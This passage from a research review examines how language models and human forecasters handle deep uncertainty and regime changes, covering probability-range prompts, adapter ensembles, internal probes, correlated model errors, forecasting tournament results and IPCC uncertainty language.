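Bogdan interprets the drop as a loss of accuracy under genuine uncertainty. The data show only that models told to reason choose "cannot be determined" less often, and whether that is a mistake depends on the item. One sample forecasting question is whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030. Trade shares usually change slowly and have long records, so reasoning might rightly lead a model to answer "no". Another sample question is whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, … belongs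 to an invented type of sequence defined by an inequality. Every term satisfies the inequality, so the answer seems to be yes, although the item doesn't define a sequence "of order 1". In a pilot, a small Mistral model never chose "cannot be determined" for this item when it answered at once but did so two-thirds of the time after seven or more steps, which the grading would count as an improvement.

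Other pilot results fit Bogdan's interpretation better. On the treaty question, the same model chose "cannot be determined" two-thirds of the time when it answered immediately, but it always named a specific outcome after seven or more steps. However, the grading can't distinguish an invented answer from a well-reasoned one. Some of the forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, and if the answers that models reached by reasoning turn out to be right unusually often, part of the drop was not an error.

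The controls don't isolate deep uncertainty either. The control questions about chance ask for a probability, such as the probability that a fair coin lands heads (0.5), whereas the forecasting questions ask for the outcome itself. If Bogdan had asked whether the coin *will* land heads, "cannot be determined" would have been the right choice there too.

### What a better test would need

Both studies compare unpredictable outcomes with questions that have a definite answer. To test for deep uncertainty, one would compare forecasts with each other, keeping the wording and the answer options the same and changing only what the forecast rests on. The question of whether a ship will arrive on schedule could come in five versions:

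| Version | What the prompt says | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | The port will pick ships to delay by lottery, and 55% will dock on schedule | 55% |
| Good record | 55% of 1,000 recent voyages were on schedule, and nothing has changed | About 55% |
| Missing fact | The same record, but the ship was due yesterday | Look it up |
| Broken record | The same record, but the route has changed in a way that has no close precedent | The record no longer applies |
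| Irrelevant news | The same record, and a similar change on a route this ship doesn't use | About 55% |

A model fails the broken-record case if it always says 55%, and fails most of the other cases if it always declines. AbstentionBench and UA-Bench already contain problems like the missing-fact case. The irrelevant-news case identifies models that react to any mention of a disruption. Models would also need to be allowed to give a probability, a range or an explanation without a number, because if they can only answer or decline, a correct 55% can be scored as an error.

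Experimenters also have to establish, without relying on the models under test, that the fourth version has no usable reference class. Several experienced forecasters could each choose a class and work out its rate independently. The question has a usable class if their rates fall between 50% and 60%, but probably doesn't if the rates run from 15% to 90%, each with a reasonable defense. An ordinary canal closure might well have a usable class, since canals have closed before.

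*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closer to this design in that it separates known odds from unknown ones, which neither Aggarwal nor Bogdan did. It offers models Ellsberg's choice between two urns of 50 balls, one with a known mix of colors and one with an unknown mix. Most of the models almost always chose the known mix, a much stronger preference than people typically show. But the problem is a textbook example, so the models may have learned the usual choice from descriptions of it.

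The urns also leave out the possibility that the list of outcomes is wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes a decision-maker who trusts a set of models but doesn't know which is right from one who suspects that all of them are wrong. To test a language model for the second kind of doubt, an experimenter could simulate a shipping line that sometimes abolishes its schedule, and include an early hint such as a dispute over its contracts. The experimenter would then check whether the language model's answer allows for any outcome besides "on schedule" and "late".

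Finally, the test needs many separate regime changes, because one change affects every case that follows it. A thousand ships delayed by the same closure would count as one test, and a single market reversal may have affected most of Aggarwal's 40 cases.

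## Asking models for probability ranges and reading their internal signals

A single probability doesn't show what it is based on, so researchers have tried asking models for a range of probabilities instead, and searching the models' internal activity for signs of missing knowledge.

### Four ways to ask for a range

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, wrote four prompts:

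- **Betting prices.** The model prices a ticket on each possible answer, which pays $1 if that answer is right. The prices must add up to $1, and a program repeats the request if they don't.
- **Lower and upper probabilities.** For each answer, the model gives the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible.
- **Sets of forecasts.** Several models, or several runs of one model, each give ordinary probabilities. The lowest and highest form the range.
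- **Possibility values.** The model rates from 0 to 1 how plausible each answer is, and how plausible it is that the right answer isn't listed. The ratings needn't add up to 1, so a high rating for an unlisted answer doesn't lower the others.

Betting prices express uncertainty about the outcome. The other prompts are meant to measure second-order uncertainty, and only the possibility prompt allows for an outcome that nobody has listed.

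For a single answer, imprecision is the width of the range. For a whole question, it is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of answers. Ten answers form 1,024 groups, so Yang and colleagues use a bound that is easier to compute:

imprecision ≤ 1 − Σ L(*y*),

where L(*y*) is the lower probability of answer *y*. The bound holds because the upper probability of a group is 1 minus the lower probability of all the other answers, and a group's lower probability is at least the sum of its members' lower probabilities.

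Suppose a ship may arrive on time, up to a week late, or more than a week late, and a model gives these outcomes lower probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 0.6, leaving 0.4 unassigned, so the imprecision is at most 0.4. A forecaster who gives a single distribution assigns all the probability, so the imprecision is 0, even for a coin toss.

Neither the bound nor the program that checks the answers uses the upper probabilities. A model could still score 0.4 after reporting upper probabilities of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, which no distribution can satisfy because they add up to less than 1.

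### Chance, examples and ambiguous questions

Yang and colleagues tested the prompts on a code-breaking task in which they controlled both chance and the model's ignorance. GPT-5 mini saw words alongside their encoded versions and had to encode a new word. The code moved each letter 13 places through the alphabet, then moved the last letter to the front. Some encoded letters, chosen at random, were in lower case. More examples help a model work out the code, but not predict which letters will be in lower case.

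With 80 examples, raising the share of random lower-case letters increased the uncertainty in the betting prices and in ordinary stated confidence, but the lower and upper probabilities hardly changed. With that share fixed at 25%, adding examples narrowed the ranges roughly in line with the model's falling error rate, while ordinary stated confidence did not improve. The possibility values changed with both chance and ignorance, so they distinguished the two less clearly.

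The team also used real questions, some of them ambiguous. One asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, though England and Wales hosted it together. Betting prices separated ambiguous questions from clear ones better than the alternatives, which included asking the model directly how likely a question was to be ambiguous.

For clear questions, the test was whether wrong answers came with more uncertainty than right ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over three datasets, asking for lower and upper probabilities scored 0.80 with GPT-5, the same as ordinary stated confidence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ranges scored 0.74 and stated confidence scored 0.70. The ranges are only modestly better at finding errors, and their main advantage is separating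 ignorance from chance.

### Ignorance or compliance

Changes in the width of a model's probability range are better evidence that it has recognized its ignorance than a wide range alone, because almost any model will give a lower and an upper probability when prompted for them. GPT-5 mini's ranges narrowed with more examples but not with less randomness, so it wasn't just adding a fixed margin to comply with the prompt.

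However, a model may have learned from ordinary writing to give a narrower range when a prompt contains more examples, without judging whether those examples still apply. In the code-breaking task, all the examples came from the code that the model then had to use, so more examples meant more relevant evidence. After a regime change, even a large number of examples may be irrelevant, as the merchant's thousand old voyages may be once the canal closes.

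Yang and colleagues did not test whether ranges widen after a regime change. One could extend their task by showing a model 80 examples and then telling it that the sender has adopted a new code. The range should become about as wide as it was with no examples if its width depends on relevant evidence, but stay narrow if its width depends on the total amount of evidence. As a control, the prompt could say that a different sender has changed codes, which should not affect the range. Aggarwal found that a longer panel of useless indicators made some models more likely to answer, which is a reason to expect that the amount of evidence affects the width too much.

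### Building the range from five models

A range can also come from differences between models, without any of them being asked for one. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) start from one language model and train five adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust its behavior. The adapters learn from different samples of the same data and vary in learning rate and size. Their five probability distributions, together with every weighted average of them, form a credal set, which gives each answer a lower and an upper probability.

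The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other answer. Suppose the adapters give answer A between 50% and 70%, B between 20% and 40%, and C between 5% and 15%. The system returns A. If one adapter instead gives A only 35% and B 55%, the ranges of A and B overlap, and the system returns both. It still rules out C, because C's upper probability of 15% is below A's lower probability of 35%.

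For open-ended questions, which have no fixed list of answers, the system writes out the likely answers and groups those with the same meaning. It then adds the probability of everything it hasn't written out to each group's upper bound, so unwritten answers can only make it more cautious. This only partly allows for missing outcomes, because it covers only answers to which the adapters already assign some probability.

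Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were right. To test whether it would commit less often when its evidence was bad, the team replaced the supporting text with unrelated text. On one multiple-choice set, the system's commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. Its remaining answers stayed accurate, presumably because the models often knew them without the text. On open-ended questions about a passage, the rate fell from 31–48% to 4–8%.

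Most of this signal seems to come from having five adapters rather than from the commitment rule. The team also averaged the same adapters and set a confidence threshold so that the averaged version answered as many normal questions as the rule did. This version answered at most 8% of the questions with a replaced passage, though on the Gemma model it still answered more than twice as many of them as the rule did.

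The rule also treats chance differently from the thresholds in earlier sections. If all five adapters give heads a 51% chance, it commits to "heads" because the adapters agree. It detects only disagreement about the odds, so a user would need a separate rule for outcomes that are hard to predict.

A replaced passage is an easier case than the canal closure because the new passage doesn't contain the answer, so the adapters' guesses differ. In the canal case, an old shipping record contains a 70% figure that looks usable, and all five adapters might output it.

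### Avoiding the unknown urn

Another approach is to look at what models choose. *Sparks of Rationality* reports a strong preference for known odds among the small open models it tested. One version of Olmo3-7B seemed to be an exception, but its choices mostly depended on the order of the options.

When the odds were stated, Qwen3-4B switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger, so a general dislike of risk doesn't explain why it avoided the unknown urn. An even mix of colors would have given that urn the same average payoff as the alternative. This suggests that the model responds to missing odds in particular.

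But the bet always paid on red, so a player who suspected that the unknown urn held few red balls would also choose the known urn, even with no aversion to unknown odds. Ellsberg ruled out this explanation by offering the bet on each color.

Familiarity with the puzzle could also explain the choice. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that newer and larger models gave human-like answers to more of the classic questions about preferences. Claude 2 did so on one of six, Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 3 Opus on four. They suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible, but better recall of textbooks would produce the same pattern.

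A less recognizable version of Ellsberg's test could use two shipping lines, one with 50 on-time arrivals in 100 voyages and one with no record. The model would choose a line for a bet that pays if the ship is on time, then for a bet that pays if it is late. Choosing the line with the record both times would reproduce Ellsberg's pattern. But the model would still learn from the prompt that one record is missing, so this wouldn't test whether it can notice that an existing record no longer applies after a regime change.

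### A signal of missing knowledge

Models may have internal signals that their answers and choices don't reveal. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find one, in this case a signal that separates two kinds of uncertainty. Any model should be unsure of the next word after "Vänern is", because many words could sensibly follow. But if a model is unsure after "Vänern is the largest lake in", it lacks knowledge, because only one continuation is right.

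Ahdritz and colleagues labeled such cases without human help by comparing a small model with a larger one. They collected words the small model was unsure about and recorded whether the larger model was almost certain or about equally unsure. They then trained a simple probe to predict this from the small model's internal activity alone.

A probe trained on Wikipedia text with LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles. It scored 0.88 on question-and-answer forums, 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings, so the signal partly carried over to other kinds of text. The small model's own entropy scored only 0.54 on Wikipedia. These figures exclude cases where the larger model was moderately sure. Including them cut accuracy in one comparison from the high 80s to about 75%.

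They also tried a method that needs no larger model. They put a suggested next word into the prompt and measured how readily the small model adopted it, expecting it to do so more readily where it lacked knowledge. This resembles the subjectivist's point that the less a forecaster knows, the further new evidence moves the forecast. The method reached a score of 0.71 on the same pair of models but failed on another family, Pythia, where it scored about 0.54.

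The labels limit what this probe can show about deep uncertainty. A question counts as knowable if the larger model is confident. Both models would be unsure about the price of copper in twenty years, so that question would get the same label as a coin toss. And if the larger model were confidently relying on an outdated fact, the question would still be labeled knowable.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

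Later researchers mostly trained probes to predict whether an answer is right. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 of them and tested them on data that differed more and more from what they had learned on. They scored each probe by rejecting the answers it rated least reliable and checking how good the rest were. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of short questions:

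| Data used to train the probe | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Attention-based probe | Answer's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

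The last column is the probability that the model gave to its own answer, so it needs no training. On short questions, only one of the trained methods beat it under any shift, scoring 0.59 in the mildest case. On long answers this probability was useless, but the middle-layer probe also fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators (2025)* also found large drops when probes were tested on other datasets, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks (2025)* describes an earlier test in which adding negations to statements reduced probes' accuracy by about 20%.

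When the data shifts, a model's internal activity still carries information about whether its answers are right, but the relationship between the two changes. Stacey and colleagues found that a new probe trained on the new data could still separate right answers from wrong ones. Retraining the probe is therefore a good remedy, but only once labeled answers from the new setting are available.

They also built a hybrid that relies less on the probe and more on the answer's own probability as inputs become less familiar. It scored 0.66 on the original data and never fell below 0.57 on short questions. The hybrid does react to novelty, but the probability it falls back on can be high because of an old record.

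### Signals that a fact is old

A signal of when a model learned something might be more useful for regime changes. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six similar datasets about named entities, one after another. A probe could then distinguish entities the model had learned about early from those it had learned about late with about 90% accuracy, even for entities the probe hadn't seen. After further training, the model itself could report with about 80% accuracy the stage at which it had learned about an entity. Differences in the model's confidence did not seem to explain the result.

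However, a model can read about an old voyage late in training, so the order of training doesn't always match the order of events. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models (2026)* addresses the problem more directly, with probes that predict whether a fact has changed since the model learned it. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.81 for a standard design and 0.89 for a more carefully controlled one.

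Those are good scores, but the probe has the same limit as a model given AbstentionBench's outdated questions. For changes that happened after training, it can rely only on how often facts of that kind have changed in the past, which helps least with a kind of change that has never happened before.

The same paper found that repeated sampling fails to detect outdated facts. A model that has learned an old answer gives it every time, so the semantic entropy is low and the answer looks reliable.

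### When every forecast shares the same assumption

Suppose five models forecast the first voyage after the canal closes. They give it a 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72% chance of arriving on schedule, when the true chance is 45%. The forecasts are 23 to 27 points too high, but no two differ by more than 4. Each error has a shared part, *s*, from assuming that the old record applies, and an individual part, *u*. The difference between two forecasts is

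(*s* + *u*₁) − (*s* + *u*₂) = *u*₁ − *u*₂.

Comparing the forecasts cancels out the error they share, so their disagreement can't reveal it. Averaging them removes their individual errors but leaves the shared one. The forecasts would give a range of 68% to 72%, which would look precise despite the shared error.

Separate language models share a good deal of their error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models (2026)*, small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. With *n* estimates and a correlation *r*, the equivalent number of independent estimates is

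*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Thirty estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones by this formula, and no number of further estimates could raise the figure above 1.7.

Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

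Reading internal activity instead of answers doesn't make the errors independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models and measured how often two of them accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

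Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims would both be wrong on 0.5% of them if their errors were independent, but on about 2.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

Probes lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers (0.28 against 0.25). Pairing models from different developers didn't help much. False agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

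Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared errors without an answer key by asking models about opposite claims. If two models accept both that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller, both have made a mistake. But models that consistently choose the false claim pass this check, as would models that give the ship a 70% chance of being on time and a 30% chance of being late. A detector trained on labeled examples of shared error had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

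The five adapters in the credal system have even more in common, because they share one base model. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's errors can remain even when all the adapters agree. In their test on harmful requests, Gemma's adapters committed on 97.2% of the requests, giving refusals, compared with 38.4% of harmless ones. This agreement was desirable, but it came from the adapters' shared safety training.

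As a next step, Manchingal and colleagues suggest training adapters to disagree according to explicit hypotheses about how the data might shift. For the merchant, one adapter could assume that the old on-time rate still holds, another that the closure resembles past dock strikes, and a third that arrivals now depend on the queue at the port. Their forecasts would spread out after the closure even if they had all learned from the same voyages. People would still have to supply the hypotheses, so the range would leave out any change they hadn't imagined.

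## The record of real forecasts by models and people

Forecasting tournaments use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no competitor can have seen the answers. Nobody controls when real trends break, as an experimenter does in a simulation, but some of the questions will happen to follow a regime change.

### Models against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Some of its questions, called dataset questions, are about how a time series such as a share price will change. The others, called market questions, come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate the probability that events will happen.

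By July 2026, the best systems were about level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had an overall score statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). On market questions, the system ranked above their median forecast. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events.

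The human data in this comparison are old and limited. The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that only the models or only the superforecasters answered. *The copier line*, a critique of the rankings, points out that the superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions, which together count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

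Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at nearly the same time. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935). That gap is equivalent to the AI team giving 69.8% to outcomes that the professionals gave 70%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, equivalent to 57% against 70%.

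Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* includes the standard prompt that Metaculus uses for its own entries. In it, Metaculus asks the model what will happen if nothing changes, and adds that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is usually good advice, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved as "no". But the prompt doesn't help a model recognize when the advice no longer applies.

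### A calibration test with a misread question

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested models' calibration with KalshiBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Nel gave five models 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after their training data ended. The prompt contained only the question and its description, with no news.

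Nel reports calibration errors ranging from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2, and suggests that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. However, GPT-5.2 probably misread the prompt, which asked for an answer and then for the probability of "yes". It answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it was apparently stating its confidence in its own answer. Nel's calculation would then have treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Three other models seem to have made the same mistake some of the time:

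| Model | Answered "no" | Gave "yes" below 50% | Accuracy | Average confidence in own answer | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |

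The last two columns are more reliable because they use the model's confidence in the answer it chose, which is the same under either reading of the prompt. All five models were still overconfident, from 4.5 points for Claude to 16 for Qwen. Their accuracy also suggests little knowledge of these events, since answering "no" every time would have been right 60% of the time.

### What an average hides

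Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events. Ninety-five are ordinary, and 76 of them (80%) happen. The other five follow a break, and only one happens. The model is overconfident by 60 points on those five but by only 3 points across all 100, which is less than the 4 points or so that chance alone would typically produce.

The Brier score hides the failure almost as well. The table shows what the model would have scored with other forecasts for those five events:

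| Forecast for the five events | Average score on the five | Average score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (break not noticed) | 0.52 | 0.178 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.165 |
| 20% (new rate known) | 0.16 | 0.160 |

A forecaster who misses the break entirely scores 0.018 worse than one who knows the new rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had earlier put superforecasters 0.017 ahead of the best models, and equated that gap with about a year of progress. A model that never notices a break could therefore outrank one that always does if it is slightly better at ordinary questions.

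False alarms also cancel the benefit quickly. If the model lowers its forecast to 50% for the five events after the break, but also for 15 ordinary ones, its total score is no better than if it had left all its forecasts unchanged.

A grader could score the five questions separately but would have very little data. If one question in twenty follows a break, about three of the superforecasters' 57 market questions would follow one.

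### Knowing that the world has moved on

Even new models are months out of date when they are released. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) lists training cutoffs of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, both of which came out in September.

Models often misidentify where their own knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that a model may state a cutoff that is too early and yet invent events from long after its training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that Nano Banana, a Google model with a documented cutoff of June 2025, described December 2024 as the future. *LLMLagBench* also found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training.

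A model that allowed for the passage of time should be less confident about events further past its training cutoff. KalshiBench shows no sign of this. Nel dates the end of Claude's training data to April 2025 and DeepSeek's to October, yet their average confidence was almost identical. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways and all the questions fell within 46 days. A better test would give one model similar questions about events one, six and twelve months after its cutoff.

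Search should help a model catch up, but tests on past events can exaggerate the benefit because, as Xu and colleagues warn, material from after the forecast date can leak in. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that on yes-or-no questions from after its cutoff, Claude Sonnet scored 0.57 without search, 0.67 with search, and 0.58 when the search had a date limit. Most of the gain from unrestricted search therefore probably came from finding the answer.

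In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training a small open model to forecast by searching reduced its calibration error from 0.099 to 0.065 when it could see the market price. The error also fell, from 0.170 to 0.103, in a run with neither search nor a market price, so better searching can't fully explain the improvement. On 104 questions where the crowd was unsure, with a market price between 30% and 70%, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25 on an ordinary Brier score, so neither model seems to have found much that the crowd had missed on these questions.

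### How people react to signs of a change

People also misjudge regime changes, sometimes by reacting too little and sometimes by reacting too much. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed participants a series of red and blue balls. The balls came from a mostly red urn at first, with a fixed chance before each draw of a permanent switch to a mostly blue one. Participants knew this chance and the mix in each urn. After every ball, they gave the probability that the switch had already happened, and Massey and Wu compared it with the answer from Bayes' rule.

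Participants overreacted most when switches were rare and the two urns had similar mixes, which made the balls a noisy signal. They underreacted most when switches were common and the signal was clear. Massey and Wu attribute both errors to people focusing on the balls they see and giving too little attention to the system that produces them.

For example, suppose the draws start from an urn that is 60% red, and before each draw there is a 2% chance of a switch to an urn that is 60% blue. If the first ball is blue, the probability that a switch has happened is only 3%. If the chance of a switch is instead 20% and the urns are 90% red and 90% blue, that probability is 69%. Someone who says 30% in both cases overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second.

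Language models may have a similar weakness, since models given new facts about a strategy game revised their forecasts by far more than the true probabilities had changed. But Massey and Wu's participants knew both regimes and the odds of a switch, so their task had a correct answer and didn't involve deep uncertainty. People might behave differently when nobody can tell them those odds.

Experienced forecasters can resist overreacting. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes how, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders increasingly bet that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market prices would have moved with the market. But the company has an interest in the superforecasters' reputation, and it chose this single case knowing the outcome.

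### Forecasts of AI progress

Steadiness worked badly for forecasts of AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
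|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open math problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

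Not every forecast was too low. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 now looks too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points.

Some forecasters suspected that past rates might not apply. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. If the old trend implied a score of 20% and the new one 80%, a forecast of 50% would be a reasonable average, but it would match neither trend. A range can convey some of the doubt about which trend applies. Three of Todd's outcomes fell within his ranges, and in the other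 two cases he forecast much slower progress than occurred.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, departed from past rates more openly. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as it described. But it replaced the old rate with a faster one rather than claiming that no rate could be trusted. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to stating the assumption behind its forecast, writing that *if* the trend continued, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Models probably reached that level by July.

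*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. As recently as this summer, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Todd says he had corrected his own mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

Alexander also reports that some experts see nothing anomalous in the misses. The misses are less independent than they look, because faster overall progress would raise scores on every benchmark. A forecaster who reasonably gave such a speed-up a 10% chance would still, one time in ten, get nearly every question wrong.

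Raising every forecast about AI would not be a safe correction either. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry and analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than a constant estimate of 50% would have scored. The estimates still helped to rank the conjectures. The model settled three of the eight that it rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 that it rated below 60%.

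### Choosing the breaks beforehand

One advantage of these records over experiments is that nobody designed the changes, so forecasters couldn't succeed by guessing what a designer had in mind. But people choose which cases to discuss after they know how things turned out. The bank collapse became an example because the superforecasters were right to hold steady, and FrontierMath became one because forecasters who did so were wrong. A fair count would also include changes that seemed likely but never came. Todd gives one such case, saying that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now and that it hasn't had one.

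Researchers also cannot rerun real events under different conditions, such as 2026 with slower AI progress, to see whether the same forecasters' estimates would then have been too high. They can replay a computer game from the same turn, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, but success at forecasting a game may not carry over to real events.

A tournament could solve the selection problem by having judges mark, before anyone knows the outcomes, which questions follow a change that may have made past rates useless. The organizers would hide the marks from forecasters and score the marked questions separately. If judges marked one question in twenty, the tournament would need about 2,000 questions to get 100 marked ones, and many of those 100 might still depend on the same few changes.

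## What an honest statement of deep uncertainty would say

A model that recognizes a change still has to tell the user about it in words the user can understand and act on. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have faced the same task for decades, and researchers have studied how readers interpreted some of their warnings.

### Separate scales for likelihood and evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses one scale for how probable an outcome is and another for how good the evidence is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out both. The likelihood scale has seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) through "about as likely as not" (33–66%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). The confidence scale runs from "very low" to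 "very high" and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on the degree of agreement. Confidence resembles what Keynes called weight and isn't a probability.

Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A model that followed this rule could say 50% for a fair coin, but not for a question it knew nothing about. Instead, authors choose a form of words according to how much they know:

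| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| Little about the process, or they can't measure it | No likelihood or confidence level. They describe the evidence, what governs the outcome and which indicators to watch |
| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence if possible, and why they don't expect the opposite |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, and any assumptions |
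| A range | A probability for the range if possible, and what determines its ends |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, if confidence is at least high |
| A full distribution | The distribution, including its extremes, if confidence is at least high |

Under these rules, an IPCC author who writes only that something is "likely" is also telling the reader that the evidence is good, but the reader can't assume this when a language model gives only a probability of 70%.

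US intelligence analysts work under a similar rule. Intelligence Community Directive 203 ties likelihood words to percentages and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The percentages vary between institutions. "Likely" means 55–80% to an intelligence analyst and 66–100% to the IPCC.

Two scales are also harder to use than one. Janzwood (2020) notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics found the IPCC applied its scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them were unclear, and that the IPCC had not updated them since 2010.

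### How a warning about ice got lost

Sea level is the IPCC's best-known case of deep uncertainty. Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and it might break up much faster than most ice models predict. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) traced how the IPCC described this danger and what regional planners did with the description. All of them had worked on IPCC reports, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

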